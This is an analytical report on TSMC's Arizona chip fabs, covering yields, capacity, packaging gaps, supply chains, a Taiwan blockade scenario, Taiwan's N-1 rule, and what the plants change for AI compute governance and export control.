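A 300-millimeter wafer has room for about 65 dies of 800 square millimeters each. If defects are scattered at random at 0.1 per square centimeter and a single defect ruins a die, the Poisson model gives a defect-free share of e^(−0.1 × 8), or about 45%. That leaves about 29 good dies per wafer. At two dies per accelerator, 10,000 wafers would make roughly 145,000 accelerators.

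The number could be considerably higher, because chip designers can switch off a damaged part of a die and sell the rest. Nvidia's H100, an earlier AI accelerator, shipped with 132 of its 144 processor blocks turned on. If every die with exactly one defect were usable, the share of usable dies would rise to 81%, and the same 10,000 wafers would make about 260,000 accelerators. But some defects hit parts the chip needs to work, and packaging ruins some good dies.

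At the lower yield, a million accelerators would need about 69,000 wafers.

### Are Arizona's yields really better than Taiwan's?

In October 2024, Bloomberg reported that TSMC's Rick Cassidy had told a webinar that the yield in Phoenix, meaning the share of usable chips, was about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. The Phoenix fab was still in trial production. A month earlier, the journalist Tim Culpan had reported that it was making Apple's A16 phone processor. TSMC did not publish the yield itself, the defect density, the product or the number of wafers behind the comparison.

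A four-point difference in yield is hard to interpret without knowing which chip it applies to. At 0.1 defects per square centimeter, a 100-square-millimeter phone die would have a yield of about 90%. Raising that by four points would require cutting defects by more than 40%, which would also raise the yield of an 800-square-millimeter AI die from 45% to about 64%. Raising the AI die's yield by four points, from 45% to 49%, would require only about 11% fewer defects.

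AMD CEO Lisa Su said in July 2025 that yields in Phoenix were comparable to those in Taiwan. But AMD was still waiting for its first production chips from the fab, so her claim can't have been based on long experience with them.

It is plausible that Phoenix's yields are about equal to Taiwan's, because TSMC had been making N5-family chips for more than four years when Phoenix entered volume production and could copy a process it had already debugged. The claim that Phoenix's yields are better rests on one remark about trial production. Neither result is much evidence of how quickly TSMC will master N3 or N2 in Phoenix.

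### How many wafers a month?

TSMC doesn't publish the current output of its Arizona fab. The company's Arizona website gives only an undated figure of "tens of thousands" of wafers a month for the campus. More specific figures range from about 12,000 to 50,000, largely because they measure different things.

| Basis | Wafers a month | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's 2020 plan | 20,000 | First fab as designed |
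| TSMC's December 2022 plan | 50,000 | First two fabs together, from a stated 600,000 a year |
| TrendForce | About 30,000 | Capacity of the first fab |
| TSMC's 2025 accounts | About 12,000 | Average output in 2025, if each wafer brought in $15,000 |

The last figure is inferred from what TSMC paid its subsidiary that year, and it would be higher if the internal price was below $15,000. The fab was also still adding capacity in 2025. The best estimate for late 2026 is 20,000 to 30,000 wafers a month.

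TSMC doesn't publish its total capacity for the N5 family either, but it can be roughly estimated from revenue. The company took in $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and the N5 family provided 28% of wafer revenue, according to 张. If wafers account for 85% of all revenue and sell for $15,000 to $20,000 each, TSMC would be selling about 185,000 to 250,000 N5-family wafers a month, and Phoenix would have 8 to 16% of the total. N3 and N2 provide another 41% of wafer revenue, so Phoenix's share of everything from N5 onward is about 3 to 7%.

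Phoenix's share of the N5 family will probably grow even if the fab adds no capacity, because TSMC is converting N5 tools in Taiwan to make N3 chips. Wei said in 2025 that about 30% of TSMC's capacity for N2 and newer nodes would eventually be in Arizona. In January 2026 he described the goal as an "independent Gigafab cluster," according to the text of the call on SemiWiki. TSMC uses "gigafab" for a site that can process more than 100,000 wafers a month.

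### Apple and AMD

GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that, according to Apple, TSMC is making more than 100 million chips for it in Phoenix in 2026, for products including the iPhone, iPad and Apple Watch. A device can contain several of these chips, so the figure isn't a count of devices. It also doesn't measure production of AI accelerators, which are far larger chips.

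At the defect rate assumed above, one wafer yields about 580 good dies of 100 square millimeters, roughly the size of a phone processor. Apple's order would take about 170,000 wafers a year, or 14,000 a month. If the average chip were half that size, the order would take a little under 7,000 a month. Apple therefore probably uses between a quarter and three-quarters of the first fab.

That would leave 6,000 to 23,000 wafers a month for other customers. If Nvidia received all of them, it could make 1 million to 4 million accelerators a year at the lower yield. Its actual output at that yield would be lower because it shares the remaining capacity with AMD and others, but Huang's "millions" is plausible.

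The AMD chips made in Phoenix are server processors, or CPUs, which do general computing and manage the work of accelerators. GeekRadar reports that AMD has "brought up and validated" its fifth-generation EPYC processors there, meaning that the chips work and have passed AMD's tests, but this doesn't establish how many AMD is selling. An EPYC processor also combines compute dies with a separate die for memory and data connections, which TSMC makes on an older process that it doesn't run in Phoenix. AMD plans to have its sixth generation made on N2 in Phoenix but has given no date.

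On TSMC's July 2026 call, Wei said that AI agents were increasing demand for CPUs in AI data centers, on top of the demand for accelerators. Still, counting an EPYC CPU as an AI chip would exaggerate how much AI computing power Phoenix produces.

### The newest accelerators need another fab

Most of the leading accelerators introduced since late 2025 use N3 or N2 for their compute dies. Phoenix can't make N3 chips until its second fab opens in 2027, or N2 chips until its third fab opens. Taiwan's N-1 rule, which requires TSMC's overseas technology to trail its most advanced technology in Taiwan, also limits how soon Phoenix can get a new node.

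| Accelerator | Node of the compute dies | Arizona fab able to make them |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra | N4 family | First, in production |
| Nvidia Rubin | N3 | Second |
| AMD MI350 series | N3 | Second |
| Amazon Trainium3 | N3 | Second |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | N3 | Second |
| AMD MI455X | N2 | Third |

Google doesn't disclose the process for its TPU accelerators, but analysts generally think Ironwood, the seventh generation, uses N3. The table shows only which fab has the right process, not whether these companies have ordered chips from Arizona.

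TSMC's customers are moving quickly to newer nodes. Between the first and third quarters of 2026, the N5 family fell from 36% of wafer revenue to 28%, while N3 rose from 25% to 33%. Wei told an analyst in April that high-performance computing and AI were driving demand for N3. By the time the second fab opens, Rubin will have replaced Blackwell as Nvidia's main product.

### The packaging gap

Making more wafers in Phoenix doesn't necessarily produce more accelerators. In July 2026 Wei said that TSMC's packaging capacity "is so tight that now it limits my customers' growth." Dies from Arizona depend on the same packaging capacity in Taiwan as dies made there. Until new packaging lines open, some of the extra wafers may only change where the dies are made.

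The first large plant to ease the problem in Arizona will probably belong to Amkor, an American company that packages and tests chips for others. In 2023, Amkor announced a $2 billion plant in Peoria, northwest of Phoenix, with Apple as its first and largest customer. The Commerce Department awarded the company up to $407 million in CHIPS Act funding in December 2024. By the time Amkor broke ground in October 2025, it had raised its planned investment to $7 billion, in two phases. It expected to finish the first building in mid-2027 and begin production in early 2028.

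TSMC and Amkor agreed in October 2024 to work together on packaging in Arizona, including CoWoS and InFO, a TSMC method common in phone processors. The agreement includes no figure for how much of the packaging plant will serve AI accelerators. Apple is the plant's main customer, so much of the early capacity could go to phone and computer chips.

TSMC's own packaging plant is further behind. The company was still applying for a permit in January 2026, Focus Taiwan reported, and began early construction work later that year. It plans to have CoWoS packaging running there by 2029. TSMC didn't specify in its December announcement which chips the lines will package, according to GeekRadar. If both companies keep to their schedules, TSMC will have made Blackwell dies in Arizona for more than two years before any plant in the state can package them.

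AI packages are also getting bigger and harder to make. In October 2026, Wei said TSMC was mass-producing packages five times the area that a lithography machine can print at once, 张 reports. TSMC is developing versions nine and 14 times that area. He said he believed no other company could yet make the current size in volume. If he is right, Amkor will have to learn the process from TSMC while TSMC moves on to larger packages.

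Intel offers another possible route, since it already runs an advanced packaging plant in New Mexico. Wei said in July that he would welcome Intel's competing method, EMIB-T, because extra packaging capacity would help TSMC sell more wafers. But a customer would have to redesign and retest the package to move a finished CoWoS design to Intel, so this route is more useful for future accelerators than for Blackwell.

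### Chemicals, gases and materials

A fab uses large amounts of very pure gases and chemicals, and some of TSMC's suppliers have followed it to Arizona. Linde, an industrial gas company, invested about $600 million in a plant to supply the Phoenix site with nitrogen, oxygen and other gases. Sunlit Chemical, a Taiwanese company, built a plant in Phoenix for the acids that clean and etch wafers. Two other Taiwanese suppliers, LCY Chemical and Chang Chun, chose Casa Grande, about an hour's drive south.

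The move has been slower than planned. *Nikkei Asia* reported in March 2024 that LCY, Chang Chun and several other suppliers had delayed or scaled back their Arizona projects because of high building costs and a labor shortage. A chemical plant needs enough nearby customers to pay for itself, and for years TSMC had only one fab in Phoenix. In his January 2025 talk at National Taiwan University, Wei said TSMC was shipping sulfuric acid from Taiwan to Los Angeles and trucking it to Arizona because this was cheaper than buying it in the United States.

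Relying on local suppliers also carries risks, as the September 2025 power failure at a gas supplier showed. Arizona's new supplier cluster has fewer backups than TSMC's long-established network in Taiwan. TSMC told investors in April 2026 that it buys helium, hydrogen and specialty chemicals from several regions and keeps safety stocks. It expected conflict in the Middle East to raise some prices but not to interrupt production soon. The United States is a major helium producer, so helium should be easier to replace in Phoenix than many other gases.

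TSMC Arizona will keep importing some of its most specialized inputs for years. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest layers. Japanese companies make nearly all of the light-sensitive coating, called photoresist, that those machines need. Most blank silicon wafers also come from abroad, although Taiwan's GlobalWafers opened a wafer plant in Sherman, Texas, in 2025. Packaging chips in Arizona will require more imports, because the advanced substrates come mainly from Japan and Taiwan, and most of them use an insulating film from one Japanese company, Ajinomoto.

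## Would the Arizona plants protect AI chip supply, and what do they change for compute governance?

If China blockaded Taiwan today, TSMC's Phoenix fab could keep making chips, but nobody could package them into AI accelerators in large numbers. Packaging plants in Arizona should begin to fix that around 2028, although the site would still depend on Taiwan for new processes. The plants change less for compute governance (overseeing AI by tracking or controlling the hardware it needs), because the US government already has a strong hold on AI chips through export controls and the American companies that design them.

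### A blockade of Taiwan

If China blockaded Taiwan by sea and air, the island's fabs would soon stop working, even if nobody attacked them. Chris Miller, author of *Chip War*, told Fortune (2023) that the fabs need regular deliveries of foreign parts, gases and chemicals. Taiwan also keeps only about two weeks' supply of natural gas, which generates around half of its electricity.

The Phoenix fab would have its own power and water. Three of the largest makers of its machines (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) are American, and ASML builds the light sources for its lithography machines in San Diego. Photoresist and blank wafers could still arrive from Japan unless the fighting spread. So the fab could probably run for months, and perhaps much longer. A firmer estimate would need figures for its stocks of parts and chemicals, which TSMC doesn't publish.

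Dies for AI accelerators made in Arizona still go to Taiwan for packaging, which, as TechSpot points out, exposes them to the same geographic risk as dies made there. During a blockade, the Phoenix plants could store finished wafers. If they made 10,000 wafers a month for Nvidia, after six months they would have dies for roughly 870,000 accelerators, at the lower of the yields estimated earlier. Intel and Amkor have advanced packaging plants outside Taiwan, but Nvidia couldn't switch to them quickly because it would have to redesign its chips. AMD's server processors would also run short, since Phoenix can't make all of their dies.

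Without masks from Taiwan, the Phoenix plants could keep printing the designs they already had but would struggle to start a new one or replace a damaged mask.

The plants' dependence on skilled staff is harder to assess. Eric Breckenfeld argued in ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?* that Arizona relies on visiting engineers from Taiwan and from ASML, and that a new building would be of little use without them. This is now less of a concern for the first fab, which has been in volume production for two years and whose Taiwanese staff would presumably stay in Phoenix during a blockade. It still fully applies to the second and third fabs. TSMC's research teams are in Taiwan, so a blockade that began while engineers in Phoenix were still learning the N3 or N2 process could delay that process there for a long time.

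Once Amkor and TSMC open their packaging plants in Arizona, they could finish some accelerators there using memory from South Korea. SK Hynix's newest memory stacks would still need a base die from TSMC, although Samsung makes its own. Taiwan's packaging capacity is also growing. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes how TSMC is turning Taibao, a town of about 40,000 people, into one of the world's largest packaging bases.

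### How much of the loss could American fabs cover?

Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a blockade of Taiwan would cut world output by about 5% in its first year, and that a war would cut it by about 10%, or $10 trillion. The Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated in 2021 that losing Taiwan's fabs for a year would cost electronics makers $490 billion in revenue, and that replacing them permanently would take at least three years and $350 billion. These figures cover all kinds of chips, and Bloomberg's also include trade and financial damage, so they don't measure the cost of losing AI chips alone.

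Phoenix has only about 3 to 7% of TSMC's capacity for N5 and newer nodes, so at present it would replace very little of the supply from Taiwan. Goals and forecasts for the whole country, which include Intel and Samsung, are higher. In 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo set a goal of making 20% of the world's leading-edge logic chips in the United States by 2030. The same industry association and consultancy forecast that the American share of capacity below 10 nanometers would reach 28% in 2032, with Taiwan still holding 47%. Both figures came before TSMC added $200 billion to its Arizona plan.

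President Trump went further in July 2026, saying the United States could have 50% of the chip market by the time he leaves office (Tseng, Lin and Chao, 2026, *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity*). This is close to impossible for leading-edge chips, because the third Phoenix fab will have barely started production, if at all, when his term ends in January 2029.

A blockade could also help Beijing gain control of TSMC. The Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* describes a scenario in which Beijing uses military pressure to drive down the company's value, then offers to buy 51% of it in return for safe passage for Taiwan's shipping. A TSMC subsidiary owns the Phoenix fab, so a buyer who controlled TSMC would also control the fab. The US government could block that part of the purchase on national security grounds, but the fab would then have to operate without TSMC's research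 and process support.

### The 50-50 proposal

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed a much larger shift in September 2025. He said Taiwan should help the United States make half of the chips it needs, which he saw as the only effective answer to Beijing's threats, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Must Help US to Make Half Its Chips, Commerce Chief Says* (2025). Ars Technica's *Taiwan rejects Trump’s demand to shift 50% of chip manufacturing into US* (2025) reported that he also connected the idea to a possible security guarantee. He reasoned that the United States could hardly defend Taiwan if it couldn't get chips during the fighting.

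Taiwan refused within days. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun, its chief trade negotiator, said that "we will not agree to such a condition" and that the latest talks had not covered it, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Rejects US Demand for Half of Chips to Be Made* (2025). Some coverage overstated the proposal. Malay Mail's *Taiwan will not agree to 50-50 chip production deal with US* (2025) describes it as half of all chip production, rather than half of American demand as Bloomberg reported.

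The January 2026 trade agreement relied on investment and tariff relief. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, it provides for $250 billion of direct investment by Taiwanese companies and another $250 billion to bring over other parts of the supply chain. Wccftech's *Big Tech Now Sees Relying Solely on Taiwan For Their Chip Needs* reports that Washington has nonetheless demanded that Taiwan move 40% of its chip output to the United States, which TSMC and Taiwanese officials dismissed as absurd.

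### Taiwan's N-1 rule

Taiwan's N-1 rule requires TSMC's overseas fabs to be at least one generation behind the best process in Taiwan. The government has changed its account of the rule several times. Data Center Dynamics reported that it lifted the restriction, which it had designed with countries such as China in mind, in early 2025. That March, the economy minister, Kuo Jyh-huei, told lawmakers it would be impossible for TSMC to make 2-nanometer or 1.6-nanometer chips in the United States in 2026, Taipei Times (2025) reported.

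The legislature then gave the policy a firmer legal basis. A new Article 22 in Taiwan's industrial innovation law lets officials attach conditions to companies' investments abroad, and the premier confirmed the government meant to use it to hold TSMC to N-1, according to heise online's *Now official*. The article is general, so ministers can tighten or loosen the limit without a new law.

In late 2025, Lin Fa-cheng, a deputy minister for science and technology, described a stricter N-2 rule that would keep overseas fabs two generations behind Taiwan. According to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban*, he said that if TSMC developed a 1.2- or 1.4-nanometer process in Taiwan, it could make 1.6-nanometer chips abroad. But the 1.6-nanometer process (A16) is only one generation behind the 1.4-nanometer process (A14), so in that case his example describes an N-1 rule.

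Officials enforce the policy when they review investments. They can reject or cancel a project that would compromise national security or damage the economy (Tom's Hardware, *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'*). In July 2026 they approved a $20 billion transfer from TSMC to its Arizona subsidiary for a fab and a packaging plant (Han, 2026, *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion Arizona expansion*). That is less than a tenth of the $265 billion plan, so TSMC will probably need many more approvals, and each one gives Taipei a chance to set terms. The fines matter much less, since the maximum is NT$10 million, or about $300,000, according to press reports in 2025.

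Whether the Arizona plans comply depends on how Taiwan counts generations. A16 is a version of N2 that delivers power through the back of the chip, and officials could treat it as a new generation or as part of N2.

| Node planned for Arizona | Likely timing there | Fits N-1? | Fits N-2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3 | Second half of 2027 | Yes, since N2 is already in production in Taiwan | Only if A16 counts as a generation |
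| N2 | Around the second half of 2028 | Yes, if A16 counts or A14 has started in Taiwan | Only if A16 counts and A14 has started |
| A16 | 2028 or later | Yes, once A14 has started | Not until Taiwan has a successor to A14 |
| A14 | Around 2030 or later | Yes, once Taiwan has a successor to A14 | Not until Taiwan is two generations past A14 |

According to SEMIVISION's *From TSMC’s Earnings to the U.S.–Taiwan Tariff Deal* (2026), TSMC started volume production of N2 in Taiwan in late 2025. It plans to start A14 in 2028. In December 2026 it confirmed that Arizona would eventually make A14 chips, as Evertiq reported in *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026). It had already unveiled two newer processes, A13 and A12, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (2026). If either counts as a full generation, Taiwan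 could let A14 go abroad sooner.

All the Arizona plans can comply with an N-1 rule. A strict N-2 rule would delay A16 and A14 by years, and might even apply to the N3 fab TSMC is now equipping. Under heavy American pressure, Taipei is more likely to interpret the generation count loosely than to stop a fab that is nearly ready.

### The silicon shield and the fear of hollowing out

The idea of a silicon shield dates from around 2000, when the journalist Craig Addison argued that the world's need for Taiwanese chips helped protect the island. China might hold back from attacking because a war would cut off chips that its own industry needs, and the United States might defend Taiwan because its economy needs them too. Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, used the phrase "silicon shield" in a 2021 article in *Foreign Affairs*.

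Moving fabs to Arizona could weaken the American motive to defend Taiwan. After TSMC's March 2025 announcement, former president Ma Ying-jeou, of the opposition Kuomintang, accused Taiwan's government of handing over the company as a protection fee. Critics also fear that engineers, suppliers and investment will follow the fabs abroad and hollow out the island's most important industry.

Taiwan's government says the center of the industry isn't moving. Cheng called the investments an "extension and expansion" of Taiwan's technology sector, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Denies US Deal Harms Economy as TSMC Builds Abroad* (2026). Kung Ming-hsin, Kuo's successor as economy minister, said the United States would never have as many TSMC plants as Taiwan, Tseng and colleagues reported. His ministry counts 19 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan, and TSMC plans 13 more there, according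 to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). If TSMC built those 13 and all 12 planned in Arizona, Arizona would have 27% of the total. Plants differ in size, but that share is close to TSMC's forecast that Arizona will have about 30% of its capacity for N2 and newer nodes. Most of TSMC's researchers also remain in Taiwan, as Lin stressed.

So the hollowing-out fear looks exaggerated for this decade, though a 30% share would be a real loss of leverage for Taiwan. It is much less clear that this leverage prevents a war. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favors a more restrained US foreign policy, disputes that the United States should defend Taiwan to protect its chip supply. It also argues that China couldn't restart captured fabs without inputs from the United States and its allies. A Council on Foreign Relations article also argues that Washington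 could make the fabs useless to China without using military force. Lyle Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, sees the shield as a possible danger to the United States.

TSMC's fabs in Taiwan give China little reason to invade if it couldn't use them afterward, but they aren't necessarily a strong deterrent either. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is about sovereignty, and export controls have already cut Chinese companies off from TSMC's best AI chips, so China has less to lose.

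### Intel as the domestic alternative

Intel, TSMC's only American rival at the leading edge, does its research in Oregon, so a blockade wouldn't separate its fabs from the people who develop their processes. In March 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC had asked Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom to join it in a venture to run Intel's factories. The following month, *The Information* reported a tentative agreement under which TSMC would own 20% of the venture. Wei then denied that TSMC was discussing any joint venture, technology licensing or transfer with another company. TSMC had little reason to want such a deal, because Intel's fabs use different machines and methods and TSMC would have been helping a competitor.

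The US government paid $8.9 billion for its own stake in Intel that August, using $5.7 billion of the unpaid grants and $3.2 billion from a program for secure military chips. Nvidia agreed to invest another $5 billion in September.

By the start of 2026, Intel was making its own processors on 18A, its newest process, in Chandler, Arizona. It had shown that it could make an advanced chip in the United States, but not that it could run a successful foundry. Its manufacturing arm lost more than $10 billion in 2025, and nearly all of its revenue came from Intel's own products. Intel also buys some of its processor dies from TSMC.

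In a blockade, Intel could offer capacity, but Nvidia would first need to redesign a chip for Intel's process, which usually takes more than a year. Intel would be far more useful if large customers had designed some products for its process before a crisis.

### Why compute governance depends on a few chipmakers

Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of accelerators or more. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that this makes hardware a practical point of control. Large clusters are hard to hide, governments can count chips, and sellers can refuse to supply them. Chips are also much harder to copy than software or research papers.

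The AI chip supply chain matters for compute governance because its main suppliers have few substitutes. Nvidia designs most accelerators, TSMC makes most of the dies, three companies make the memory, and ASML alone builds the most advanced lithography machines. A government that can influence any of these companies can affect nearly everyone who wants to train a large model. If a dozen unconnected companies could make the same chips, buyers could avoid the ones that kept records.

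The Phoenix fabs hardly change this concentration, since TSMC owns them as well as the fabs in Taiwan. A successful Intel foundry would add another manufacturer to oversee, though one also under American law.

### What an American location adds

*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) includes chip factory inspections among ten ways to check whether countries are keeping an agreement on AI. It covers chip factories in general. American officials could obtain a warrant or subpoena for a Phoenix fab's records without asking another government, whereas they would need Taipei's cooperation for a fab in Taiwan. If an agreement included China, however, the United States would have to admit foreign inspectors to Phoenix, which could be politically harder than having them inspect a plant in a third country.

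The Commerce Department already monitors TSMC Arizona's CHIPS Act award through financial and program reports, according to the government's award page. Those reports serve to protect public money, and there is no sign that they track individual AI chips.

The Defense Production Act gives the president a stronger power, which is to make a company in the United States fill certain orders first when national defense requires it. During a blockade, the government could use it to decide who got the wafers made in Phoenix. This may be the biggest practical difference that having the plants in the United States makes, but it wouldn't let the government see how anyone used the chips.

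Fab records would also give only a rough count of accelerators. The earlier estimate for 10,000 wafers ranged from 145,000 to 260,000 accelerators, depending on yield and on how many damaged dies Nvidia can use. Test results would narrow that range. A packaging plant would give a better count, because each accelerator becomes a single finished product there. Arizona's future packaging plants could therefore matter more for oversight than the fabs.

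### The reach Washington already has

American export law covers many chips that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, the government claims authority over certain advanced chips made abroad with American tools or software, and every leading-edge fab uses both.

A November 2026 rule shows how far this authority extends into TSMC's plants in Taiwan. Under the rule, chipmakers may no longer rely on a customer's own description of how powerful a design is (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*). TSMC reportedly responded by stopping some shipments to Chinese designers, including chips made on decade-old processes, a result that did not depend on having a fab in the United States.

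The rule addresses a weakness exposed in 2024, when the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made die in an AI accelerator from Huawei, a company that American rules barred TSMC from supplying. The order had apparently come through another Chinese designer, Sophgo. TSMC's production records would have shown the dies and the stated customer, but not where the dies were going. To learn that, an inspector at a fab in any country would have needed to question the design or investigate the buyer.

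For American designs, the design companies hold the most useful records. Nvidia knows how many accelerators it orders from every fab and which companies buy them first, and US authorities can already demand that information. The government can also require chips to pass through the United States. A January 2026 export rule required US testing before certain AI chips could go to China, and a 25% tariff announced around the same time appears to target the same chips, according to Gibson Dunn.

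### After the chips are sold

Neither the company running a fab nor Nvidia automatically knows where an accelerator ends up after several resales. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Smuggling remained a concern in December 2026, when members of Congress questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang about smuggled chips the same week TSMC broke ground on its fifth fab, according to Associated Press' *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona* (2026).

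Location verification could help. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers away. A chip registered in Singapore but moved to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, couldn't reply to a server in Singapore that quickly.

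The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require a location check of this kind on export-controlled AI chips within 180 days of becoming law. Nvidia has developed its own location-checking software, which customers can choose to install. These checks wouldn't show who was using a chip or for what, and a Chinese company could still rent accelerators in another country over the internet. An owner could also disconnect a chip, although the missed check would at least give investigators a lead.

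These proposals apply to chips from any fab. Arizona could help at the testing and packaging stage, where a manufacturer can match each chip's secret key to a serial number and a first buyer. American inspectors could supervise that step in Phoenix and start a register of finished accelerators. The register would be of little use unless it also covered TSMC's packaging plants in Taiwan, which will probably package most of the world's accelerators into the 2030s.
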